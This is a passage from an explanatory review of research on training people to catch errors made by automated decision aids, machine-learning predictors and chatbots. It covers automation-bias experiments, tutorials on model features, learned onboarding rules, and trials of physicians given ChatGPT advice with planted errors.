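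Bahner and colleagues see some good in this, because an operator who distrusts only the function that fails is better calibrated than one who distrusts the whole aid, and can keep using the parts that work. They contrast their results with earlier work by Muir and Moray, who found that distrust did spread between functions of a system. Bahner and colleagues had only 11 or 12 people in each group, however, so they could have missed a small spread.

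The specific effect may come more from habit than from trust. To find faults the aid hasn't announced, a trainee has to open readings periodically while nothing seems wrong, whereas to check a diagnosis she has to know which readings would contradict it and open them at the right moment. Practising one routine gives her no practice at the other, regardless of how much she trusts the aid.

On either explanation, a trainer has to plant errors of every important kind. For our doctor, the practice cases should include a patient who is bleeding without any alert and a patient whom the aid wrongly diagnoses with sepsis. A trainer can fit both into an afternoon, but in ordinary use the doctor is even less likely to meet both kinds of error than to meet either one. If an aid is wrong in 1% of cases, and half of these errors are missed emergencies and half are wrong diagnoses, the doctor needs about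 730 cases for a 95% chance of meeting at least one of each, compared with 299 for an error of either kind.

It is less clear how finely a trainer should divide errors into types. The Berlin experiments compared two broad types, missed faults and wrong diagnoses. A doctor who has seen the aid mistake bleeding for sepsis may or may not be better at noticing when it mistakes a blood clot for pneumonia. If she learns to be careful only about sepsis, no practice session could cover enough kinds of error.

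### One early wrong diagnosis

In the second experiment of *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested whether one wrong diagnosis from the aid is enough to make people more careful, and whether the effect survives a run of correct advice. They randomly assigned 88 engineering students to four groups of 22. All had learned to diagnose faults without the aid and heard a warning to cross-check its diagnoses. The students used a version of the aid that carried out the repair itself once they confirmed the diagnosis.

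For two of the groups, the first diagnosis was wrong. The session then had either five correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by a final wrong one. The researchers told everyone to expect two and a half hours of work, so that nobody would become more alert because the end was near. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier wrong diagnosis | One earlier wrong diagnosis |
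|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, students who had encountered an earlier error by the aid were much less likely to follow its last one. But only 11 students followed the last error, so the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. In the test that Manzey and colleagues used, the probability that chance would produce such a difference is below 3%. In an exact test, which suits small counts better, it is about 5%.

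Almost all of the difference comes from the shorter session. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students without the earlier experience and two with it followed the wrong diagnosis, which is no evidence of a benefit. The effect may fade within two hours, or 22 people per group may be too few to show it. Which explanation is right matters a great deal to an employer who wants operators to stay alert for months.

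The click log supports the more hopeful interpretation. In the two-hour sessions, students who had met an early error opened 97.4% of the readings they strictly needed to verify a correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not close during the sessions. Their trust fell sharply after the early error and recovered slowly, over about 20 correct diagnoses, while their checking stayed nearly perfect. A hospital that surveyed its doctors' trust in an aid might therefore conclude that the training had worn off even though the doctors were still checking as carefully as before.

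The results also suggest that success does not always make people check less. Among students who had met no early error, trust rose with each half-hour of good advice until the final failure. But they kept opening the same share of necessary readings, and those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than those who had seen five. In the first experiment in the same paper, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening over 90% of the essential ones, so they seem to have become more efficient rather than careless. The sessions lasted only a few hours, however, and checking could still decline more slowly over months of work.

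Reichenbach and colleagues had already reported the results for these 88 students two years earlier, so the two papers count as one experiment.

The alarm light stayed red after a wrong repair, so the students also got the quick feedback that doctors often lack. If a hospital relies on a doctor to learn from the first failure at work, it needs to make sure somebody tells her about it.

### Looking at the evidence without noticing it

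Experiencing the aid's failures could reduce errors by making people look at more evidence. This would not help everyone, because some people follow a wrong diagnosis even after looking at all the evidence against it. In the experiment with missed faults, about a fifth of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every relevant reading.

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without one. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one. Although the researchers had warned all the aided students to check the aid's diagnoses, 18 of the 42 followed it. Only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault, so it was not especially difficult, and the aid must have caused most of the mistakes. Of the 18 who followed the aid, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to check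 its diagnosis.

Judging by the timing of their clicks, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid. Those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no more time than usual, which suggests they treated the readings as normal.

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who had followed the aid, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Another four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 students who had rejected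 the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing", and it limits what an instruction to check can achieve. A hospital could require our doctor to open the blood results before she accepts a diagnosis. Even if the computer's records showed that she always did, she could still glance at a falling blood count, expect it to fit the diagnosis of sepsis, and remember it as normal. A trainer might do better to ask her to write down what the results show before she sees the diagnosis, or at least before she accepts it, though the Berlin experiments did not test this.

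Experiencing failures may improve people's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, or it may only make them readier to reject any diagnosis. In AutoCAMS, the readings always clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, so anyone who read them carefully could tell whether a diagnosis was right. More checking should therefore have improved sensitivity. We expect a smaller gain on a ward, where the evidence against a diagnosis is often ambiguous. The papers can't confirm the gain even for AutoCAMS, because they don't compare how often exposed and merely warned students rejected correct diagnoses. In the first experiment, students with the aid ordered the right repair for nearly 100% of the faults it diagnosed correctly, so a warning at least did not make them reject much good advice.

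### Teaching people about automation bias

Trainers could also try to get the benefit of experienced failures without planting errors, by explaining to operators why people tend to follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But one of Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier's flight studies found that a lesson about the bias did reduce some errors. The original report shows that these findings conflict less than they seem to.

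*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a computer task that imitates parts of flying an airliner. The participants, who were students rather than pilots, used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also pressed buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered a red zone. An aid announced these events and told the participants what to do.

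The first study in the report suggests that a warning may not be enough, because people can doubt an aid in general and still fail to check it when it is wrong. Skitka told students with the aid that it could miss events or give wrong directives, but that the gauges and other instruments were always right. The students came to believe that only about 82% of the aid's directives were correct, when 94% were. Yet on average they followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives and missed 2.44 of six events that the aid failed to announce. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six events.

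The second study tested training with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Skitka told all of them that the aid was quite reliable but not perfect. Skitka then told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and a second group that they must. The third group was also told to check every directive, butSkitka explained to them that people tend to rely too much on decision aids, and described omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students in each condition saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

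After five minutes of practice, the students completed four simulated flights, in which the aid gave six wrong directives and failed to announce six events.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| Lesson about the bias, and you must check | 2.59 |

The lesson reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the mildest instruction. It had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Working in pairs and seeing the word "Verify" made no difference to either kind of error. The journal article *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) gives the same account of the training.

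The NASA report's test statistic for the effect of training, F = 12.80, would be overwhelming evidence, but it needs correction. If the three groups were equal in size, the report's averages and standard deviations give a value of only about 3.8. (An intermediate step in the calculation comes to 12.6, so somebody may have copied the wrong line.) A value of 3.8 would still arise by chance only about 3% of the time. On the corrected figures, however, chance could easily account for the difference of 0.72 errors between the group given the lesson and the group simply ordered to check, which Skitka also reports as significant.

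Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that training can't prevent automation bias is right if "prevent" means "eliminate", but too strong if it means "reduce". Even the students who had the lesson followed 43% of the wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. An order to check and a reminder on the screen achieved little or nothing. But the lesson did reduce one kind of error, and in Manzey's own experiments exposure to failures reduced both kinds, as long as the exposure matched the error.

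The study tested students, so it also does not show that trained flight crews do better. The training helped students whether they worked alone or in pairs, but having a second person did not help. In a companion study at NASA Ames, professional pilots working in pairs were also prone to automation bias.

The lesson may have reduced only commission errors because a directive on the screen reminds people of it, whereas they get no reminder when the aid misses a problem. The Berlin students who practised with faults the aid missed got better at noticing unannounced problems, which suggests that experience can work where a lesson failed. But they had also spent hours learning their task, while Skitka's students had five minutes of practice. No experiment here compared a lesson about the bias with the same amount of time spent on planted failures.

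### Longer practice and compulsory checking

An employer that finds it too difficult to plant errors could let operators practise for longer instead. Singh, Tiwari and Singh trained 120 non-pilots to use automation in a flight simulator for either 30 or 60 minutes. The automation had low, moderate or high reliability, and participants had to detect its malfunctions while also steering and managing fuel. High reliability increased complacency. The summary of the experiment mentions no benefit from the extra half-hour of training, but this is only weak evidence that there was none.

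Parasuraman and Manzey's review argues more firmly that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that experts are complacent too. One reason to expect this is that if an aid makes no errors during practice, doubling the practice will not expose trainees to any. Even if the aid is wrong in 1% of cases, a trainee would need about 470 cases for a 95% chance of encountering at least two errors, whereas the exposed students in Berlin encountered two errors in ten faults.

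However, a doctor who saw the aid fail in a fifth of her practice cases may expect it to fail that often on the ward, and waste time on checks that aren't worth making. The trainer can tell her that errors are much rarer at work, but that may also make her less careful. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a single wrong diagnosis was enough to increase checking, so a trainer may not need to plant many errors of each kind.

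Another approach is to make people practise checking instead of telling them to do it. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) had participants gather evidence about how ships were moving, with help from a machine-learning aid. Left to themselves, people tend to make such judgements on too little evidence, and often use an aid when they shouldn't or ignore it when it would help. Participants therefore had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid at first. Afterwards, they could choose how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid.

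Once participants could choose, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required, but they still did better than in trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues conclude that briefly practicing good habits can improve later decisions, and suggest this kind of training for work in which operators want to decide for themselves when to use an aid.

For our doctor, compulsory practice might mean opening the blood results and examining every simulated patient before the software lets her accept a diagnosis. She would learn how long a proper check takes and what it can reveal, which she would not learn from being told to check. The ship-tracking results support this idea only modestly, because the improvement over unaided trials may have come from the aid itself rather than the training. They also concern how much evidence people gather and how often they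 use an aid, not whether they notice its mistakes. To test that, researchers would need to add wrong outputs to the free-choice trials and compare the participants with people who had practised for just as long without the requirement.

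## Training people who receive predictions from machine-learning systems

Trainers need to know an aid's typical errors and limits before they can include those errors in practice exercises or lecture on the limits. With a machine-learning system, trainers first have to discover these errors and limits, because nobody wrote the system's rules. Programmers give a computer thousands of past cases with known outcomes, and the computer adjusts a model until its predictions fit those outcomes as well as possible.

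### What people can learn about a rule that nobody wrote

If programmers had written the sepsis aid's rule, a lecturer could simply teach it to doctors, for example that a fever together with a fast pulse raises an alert. A learned model might instead combine hundreds of readings, each with its own numerical weight. Someone could print all the weights of the simplest models, but the doctor couldn't remember them or apply them at the bedside. For a large neural network, even an expert couldn't use the list of weights to predict which patients the model will get wrong.

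System instruction therefore has to teach patterns of success and failure, for example that the aid diagnoses pneumonia well but does badly with patients who have just had surgery. Such patterns have many exceptions. If the aid is correct for 60% of these surgical patients, a doctor who rejected all its advice on them would reject three correct diagnoses for every two wrong ones. Whether she should reject it depends on how well she would diagnose the patients alone, so a useful pattern has to describe how accurate the aid is compared with the person using it.

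The training people need also depends on what the model learned to do. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) distinguishes models that copy human judgment, such as those that recognise objects in photographs, from models that find patterns people don't know, such as those that predict which defendants will commit a crime on bail. Someone who doubts a prediction of the first kind can look at the photograph, but there may be nothing to look at that would settle a doubt about the second kind, so training for the second kind has to teach the task as well as the aid.

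### General lessons about AI and its errors

A general lesson takes the least effort to prepare, because the same lesson can be used for any system. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people choose job applicants with a dashboard that showed an AI system's analysis. Some participants received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision.

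Participants who had heard about errors checked the applicants' data more thoroughly than those given only general information. The Berlin experiments couldn't show such an effect because every group received a warning. Reminding people of their responsibility did not increase checking. This surprised Kupfer and colleagues, since responsibility had reduced automation bias in an earlier flight simulator study. Telling people they are responsible may have less effect than making them expect to answer for the result.

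It is less clear that the extra checking led to better choices. Across the experiment, people who checked more chose more suitable applicants, but conscientious people might do both regardless of what they are told. The group that had heard about errors also rated its own decisions more highly, which would be worrying if the decisions were no better.

A longer course doesn't remove the problem. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. All the physicians in the trial had the training, so it didn't measure how much the training helped. But a hospital should not assume that doctors who take such a course will catch the aid's errors.

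### Tutorials on the features a model uses

A tutorial can also teach people which features of a case a particular model relies on. Lai and colleagues tested this with 1,600 hotel reviews, half genuine and half invented by crowd workers. A simple model that gave each word a weight classified 86.3% of new reviews correctly. The word "Chicago" counted towards a review being fake, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places.

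Some tutorials listed guidelines, for example that genuine reviews say more about the layout of the room. In others, participants judged whether each of ten reviews was genuine, then saw the right answer and the model's answer, with the ten words that most influenced the model's answer highlighted in colour.

In the first experiment, 480 crowd workers in six groups each judged 20 new reviews without help from the model. Those who had taken a tutorial were right about 60% of the time. All five tutorial groups did better than the group without one, but the difference was statistically significant only for the groups given guidelines or ten randomly chosen examples. Choosing the examples with an algorithm to cover the model's most important words brought no measurable benefit.

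Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which training worked, so an employer who relied on course evaluations might well pay for the wrong course. About 90% of participants given both guidelines and algorithmically chosen examples called their tutorial useful. Randomly chosen examples were significantly less popular, though there was no sign in the experiment that they taught people less.

In a second experiment with another 480 people, everyone took the combined tutorial, and most groups also received help from the model while judging the reviews. Colouring words to show which answer each one supported raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the model's answer, even with a statement that the model was about 86% accurate, did not significantly improve accuracy further. Accepting every answer would have given a score of about 86%, so people must have rejected many correct answers even after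 the tutorial.

Lai and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that 26 of the 320 people given effective help (8.1%) scored higher than the model on their 20 reviews, but luck could explain this. If one judge is right 70% of the time and another 86.3% of the time, and their errors are independent, the less accurate judge will score higher on about 7% of sets of 20 reviews.

A third experiment compared training with no training more directly, and every group saw coloured words on the screen. Training helped whether the explanations came from the simple model or from BERT, a neural network that classified 90.9% of reviews correctly. People did better with the simple model's explanations than with BERT's, although BERT was more accurate.

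These experiments measured how well people judged reviews, not how often they noticed that a prediction was wrong. By chance, the model classified all ten tutorial examples correctly, so trainees practised with an aid that made no errors.

A tutorial on features could still help people catch errors if they learn why a feature matters. For example, a model may treat "Chicago" as a sign that a hotel review is fake, but in a review of a New York hotel the word may only be a comparison with another trip. Someone who knows why the word usually suggests a fake can see that the reason doesn't apply here, while someone who has only memorised the rule will make the same mistake as the model. In interviews with 16 engineering students, all 12 who had seen examples were confused about why the words were highlighted, and seven of them relied on memorising words or matching patterns. Trainers can't always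 explain why a feature matters, either. The highlighted words in one example included "be", "my" and "will", and it is hard to say what a doctor should conclude from similarly obscure features in a set of blood results.

### Practice on chosen examples

Practice with feedback can teach people where the aid fails. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) mentions an earlier experiment in which seven hand-picked examples helped crowd workers detect the failures of an AI system that answered questions about images. Mozannar and colleagues wanted an algorithm to pick the examples.

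Their algorithm for choosing training examples assumes that people start with a habit of either relying on the AI or not. It also assumes that when an example shows people they should have done the opposite, they switch in similar cases and keep their habit in the rest. The algorithm repeatedly adds whichever example would prevent the most mistakes by such a learner. In a simulation with small photographs, four examples raised an ideal learner's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%.

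Real people learned less in an experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, which asked crowd workers questions about passages from Wikipedia. A simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The taught group worked through nine examples. For each one, participants answered the question, learned whether they and the AI had been right, saw two contrasting questions and words typical of the topic, and wrote down a rule, ideally something like "the AI is good at soccer". They were then given 15 new questions, with their rules on the screen, and could either answer each one themselves or hand it to the AI.

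The 50 participants who had lessons scored 58.2 out of 100 for how well their answers matched the correct ones, and the 50 who had no lessons scored 57.6. The taught group was at a disadvantage because they had to decide from the topic alone, while the untaught group could see the AI's answer before accepting it. But the lessons took an extra ten minutes, and the untaught group got no practice in that time.

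Half of the taught participants wrote the right rules. They scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half, but people who read carefully enough to find the rules probably also answer questions better. Even so, they rarely used the rules. They scored 53.4 on the questions they handed over to the AI, little better than the 47 or so expected from handing over questions at random, since the AI was right on seven of the 15. Following their rules consistently would have brought that score close to 100. Similarly, a doctor who passes a test on an aid's weaknesses may still accept its advice in the cases where it is weak.

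### Finding the cases where people rely on the AI wrongly

Because half of the participants had failed to find the rules, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used software to find and write them, as described in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. People first do the task both alone and with the AI, while researchers record when they use its answer. This shows when people rely on the AI by default, and how often they and the AI are right on each kind of case.

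An algorithm then looks for groups of similar cases in which people's default is costly. The gain from teaching a rule for a group of cases is

gain = errors under the default − errors under the rule

where the rule is either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. The algorithm keeps a group only if the gain is large enough, and constraints on its size and consistency keep the lesson clear. In the made-up example below, each group has 100 patients, and which patients the doctors follow the aid on has nothing to do with whether it is right.

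| Patients | Aid right | Doctors right alone | Doctors follow the aid on | Default errors | Better rule | Errors under the rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After surgery | 60% | 75% | 80 patients | 37 | Ignore it | 25 | 12 |
| Possible pneumonia | 95% | 80% | 90 patients | 6.5 | Use it | 5 | 1.5 |
| On a rare heart drug | 40% | 70% | 5 patients | 31.5 | Ignore it | 30 | 1.5 |

The aid performs worst with the heart drug, but the doctors already ignore it for nearly all of those patients, so a lesson about the drug would prevent few errors. They would gain eight times as much from a lesson about surgical patients.

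The trainer needs to know where the aid makes mistakes and where people make mistakes without it. In simulations for the earlier paper, leaving out the learners' default habits hardly reduced the benefit of teaching, but leaving out information about their own errors removed about two-thirds of it. A hospital with only the manufacturer's accuracy figures can't train its staff well.

Next, a language model writes a description of each group, based on 15 cases from inside the group and five from outside. The software looks for counterexamples, meaning cases outside the group that fit the description well and cases inside it that fit badly, and the language model revises the description to account for them. For one group of road images, the first description was of a highway at night in various weather conditions. It left out that the road was empty, because captions mention cars only when there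 are some. After two rounds of counterexamples, the description included the lack of traffic.

The lessons are short. The trainee first reads a card with the AI's purpose, training data and average accuracy. She then decides on a case from one of the groups and learns whether she and the AI were right. After that, she sees the description of the group, the recommended choice, how accurate people and the AI are on such cases, and more examples. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

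Mozannar and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred images of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, a chatbot model much weaker than today's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Everyone who worked with the AI had read the card.

| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
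| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Full lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Practice with feedback, no descriptions | 80.4 | not tested |
| Full lessons, and recommendations during the test | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Recommendations during the test only | 81.4 | 69.8 |

The full lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). Trainees also used the AI's answer more often, on 25.5% of images instead of 16.5%. They apparently became better at choosing when to use it, or at the task itself. The AI and unaided people were almost equally accurate, so using the AI's answer more often at random would have left accuracy at about 79%.

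The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Practice with feedback but no descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy, which Mozannar and colleagues take to suggest that the full lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, little more than the standard error of the difference, so chance could easily explain the gap. The lessons without descriptions also used groups found by a different algorithm. The result is fairly good evidence that practice is better than no practice, but weak evidence that the descriptions help.

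The lessons had no effect on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons had little to add because GPT-3.5 scored 20 points higher than unaided people, and that its written explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people could already tell when to doubt it. The lead matters because each lesson applies to a whole group of cases. A lesson to ignore the AI on a subject helps only if people do better than the AI on that subject, and there are few such subjects when the AI is far ahead overall. People may still get many individual questions right that the AI gets wrong, but they can't identify those questions by subject.

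This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the method with newer and better models. As a model improves, the groups in which people outperform it presumably shrink, and each update may change which groups those are. The hospital would have to collect new data from its doctors after each update. Showing the rules on screen as recommendations during the work would cost less than a course, but the recommendations did no better than the full lessons in either task. On the multiple-choice questions, people who had only the recommendations did worst of everyone with AI help.

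### Work without an answer key

*Training Towards Critical Use* (2023), by Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, points out that research on training usually compares each decision with a correct answer that reflects both the outcome the AI is meant to predict and the goal of the person deciding. In social work, criminal justice and healthcare, there is often no such answer.

Suppose a risk score predicts whether a court will remove a child from home within two years, but the social worker wants to know whether the child is in danger now. She overrides a low score, visits the family and arranges help, and the court never removes the child. In the records, the low score will look correct and her decision will look like a mistake. If a trainer used those records to find cases where workers rely on the score too little, workers would learn to stop making such visits.

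Kawakami and colleagues want people to learn to weigh predictions against their own knowledge. A trainer could then judge a worker partly by her reasons, for example whether she overrode a prediction because a caller told her something that wasn't in the model's data. The trainer wouldn't need to know the correct decision, but reasons are harder to score than answers, and a worker can give a convincing reason for a bad decision.

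Some workers have had hardly any training of either kind. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped staff at a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania decide which reports to prioritise. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports, from interviews and observation at the agency, that workers had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool or how to work with it effectively. The researchers started designing training materials with the workers, including the training's goals and how to measure them. This makes sense where workers know best what a good decision looks like.

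### Job experience compared with training

Experienced staff may need training too. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled very experienced readers much less often than inexperienced ones, but even the very experienced readers were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. When the suggestions were right, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so a test with only correct suggestions would have shown almost none of the benefit of experience.

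The radiologists' experience was with mammograms. They believed that the AI product was new, so they can't have known its weaknesses. They could compare its suggestion with their own, better reading, but this only partly protected them from wrong suggestions.

A small experiment suggests something similar. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each of 21 clinicians the records of four children. About half of the clinicians had completed their medical training, and none had any formal education in AI. For two of the children, an AI tool suggested a diagnosis and underlined sentences that described possible signs of autism.

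| | Accuracy when the tool was right | Accuracy when the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in medical training | 68.75% | 0% |
| Completed medical training | 56.25% | 66.67% |

The 0% is less dramatic than it looks because it represents only four decisions, and the 66.67% represents four out of six. These are the only counts that fit the reported percentages, given 42 decisions in total and 57.14% of them correct. In an exact test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Leroy and colleagues report a significant interaction between training and whether the tool was right (p = 0.031), but that result is based on the same ten decisions.

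The fully trained clinicians also rejected more of the tool's correct suggestions than the trainees did, seven of 16 compared with five. Their d', which measures how well they told wrong suggestions from right ones, was about 0.59, less than half that of the untrained operator in the example at the start. Some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may therefore have been a readiness to disagree with any advice. They were also more confident than the trainees, and clinicians' confidence was high whether or not the tool was right, so a supervisor couldn't use it to identify decisions that needed checking.

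Leroy and colleagues also cite research in which certified training and experience as a physician reduced agreement with wrong AI recommendations without eliminating it. None of these comparisons could assign experience at random. Senior radiologists differ from junior ones in more than the number of mammograms they have read, since people who read them poorly may have left the profession.

Experience seems to help a doctor diagnose a patient from the results without relying on the aid, while training about the aid can teach her when to distrust it. Learning that the aid often mistakes bleeding for sepsis is of limited use to a novice who can't recognise bleeding. An experienced doctor could recognise it, but may not check for it if nobody has told her that the aid makes this mistake.

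People can also have information that the model lacks. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag give this as one reason to leave the final decision to a person. A hotline worker who has heard a caller describe a child's injuries may have grounds to reject a low risk score without knowing how the model works. The radiologists had no such advantage, because everything they knew about the patient was in the image, which the AI had supposedly analysed too. Trainers should therefore find out what information operators have that the aid lacks, and have them practise using that information on cases where it contradicts the prediction.

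## Training people who review chatbot output

A sepsis aid gives the same kind of output every time, but a chatbot answers whatever people ask, in fluent prose with reasons, and may answer differently if they reword the question. Trainers can't list its typical errors for every possible question, so courses for reviewers tend to be general. These courses, usually called "AI literacy", teach how language models work and fail, and give advice on writing prompts, the questions and instructions that a user types.

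A training course could change how readily reviewers accept the chatbot's answers (their criterion), or it could make them better at telling wrong answers from right ones (their sensitivity).

### Physicians who had taken a course

Twenty hours of training did not stop doctors from following a chatbot's mistakes in a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025). They described the plan in *Trust or Verify?* and the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources.

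Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the experimenters put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations, trying to choose errors that a trained doctor could identify. Three physicians then graded each participant's diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the participant was in.

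| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and the share of correct first choices by 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages understate the harm because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group scored about 62% on the other three, on either measure. That assumption could be wrong, since a doctor who notices one error may start to doubt good advice too. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so those who read the wrong recommendations probably did even worse.

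The course was evidently not enough to protect doctors, who still lost 14 points when given flawed advice. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points to the same advice, the course halved the damage, but if they would also have lost 14, it had no effect. Researchers would have to randomise the training as well as the errors to find out.

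No group worked without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether doctors given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

In an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 licensed physicians had all received AI training, and those with access to a chatbot scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without. By contrast, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that giving some of 50 physicians access to a chatbot did not significantly improve their reasoning. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources, so those with access could have gained a lot by relying on it.

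The difference between these two trials may have causes other than the training. They used different doctors and different cases, and the trained doctors without a chatbot scored so low that they had much more room to improve. Even if the training did make the difference, it may only have taught doctors to copy the chatbot more. That would greatly improve scores in a trial where the chatbot is usually right, but might lower them in one where errors were planted in its output.

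### Accuracy cues beside the recommendations

A hospital could also give trained doctors more information while they work. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians who had AI training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. According to the trial's listing on DecenTrialz, a website for finding clinical trials, participants needed at least ten hours of structured training. The physicians again had six cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the experimenters again planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

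Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a cue for each recommendation and ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Each cue was a number and a green, amber or red traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

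This is about half the drop in doctors' performance that the errors caused in the earlier trial. But the two figures come from different doctors and different chatbots, so we can't conclude that cues reverse half of that drop.

The traffic light probably had a larger effect than the benchmark figure. The figure is the same for every case, so it can't show doctors which three of the six recommendations are wrong. It could also have misled them in this trial, because ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark has nothing to do with errors inserted later. The light varies from case to case, so it gives doctors new evidence to combine with their own. The trial can't confirm this explanation, because the same doctors saw both cues.

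How well the light works on a ward would depend on whether the other models make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. The light turns red if the three other models detect an error that an experimenter planted. But if all four models learned the same outdated treatment from similar training texts, the light would be green for wrong advice, and a doctor who had learned to rely on it would be worse off than one with no light. A fairer test would use errors that ChatGPT made by itself.

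Neither trial compared people who had a lesson with people who did not.

### A lesson in using the chatbot

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, report a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The consultants first did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of prompting, which used videos and documents to explain how to use the system effectively.

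Roughly half of the consultants worked on a case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in interviews with company insiders changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to pick the wrong brand even when given the interviews.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting lesson |
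|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Access to GPT-4 clearly made consultants less accurate. The evidence that the lesson reduced their accuracy further is weaker. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared the GPT-4 groups with and without the lesson three times, adjusting differently for the consultants' backgrounds, and found p-values of 0.082, 0.095 and 0.088. A simple calculation gives a similar result. The group that had the lesson was 10.6 percentage points less accurate, with a standard error of about 6.0, so the 95% confidence interval for the lesson's effect runs from about one point more accurate to about 22 points less accurate.

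The lesson taught people how to use GPT-4, not how to catch its errors, so the result isn't evidence against training in error detection. It does suggest that employers shouldn't expect people who learn to use GPT-4 to also learn to catch its errors.

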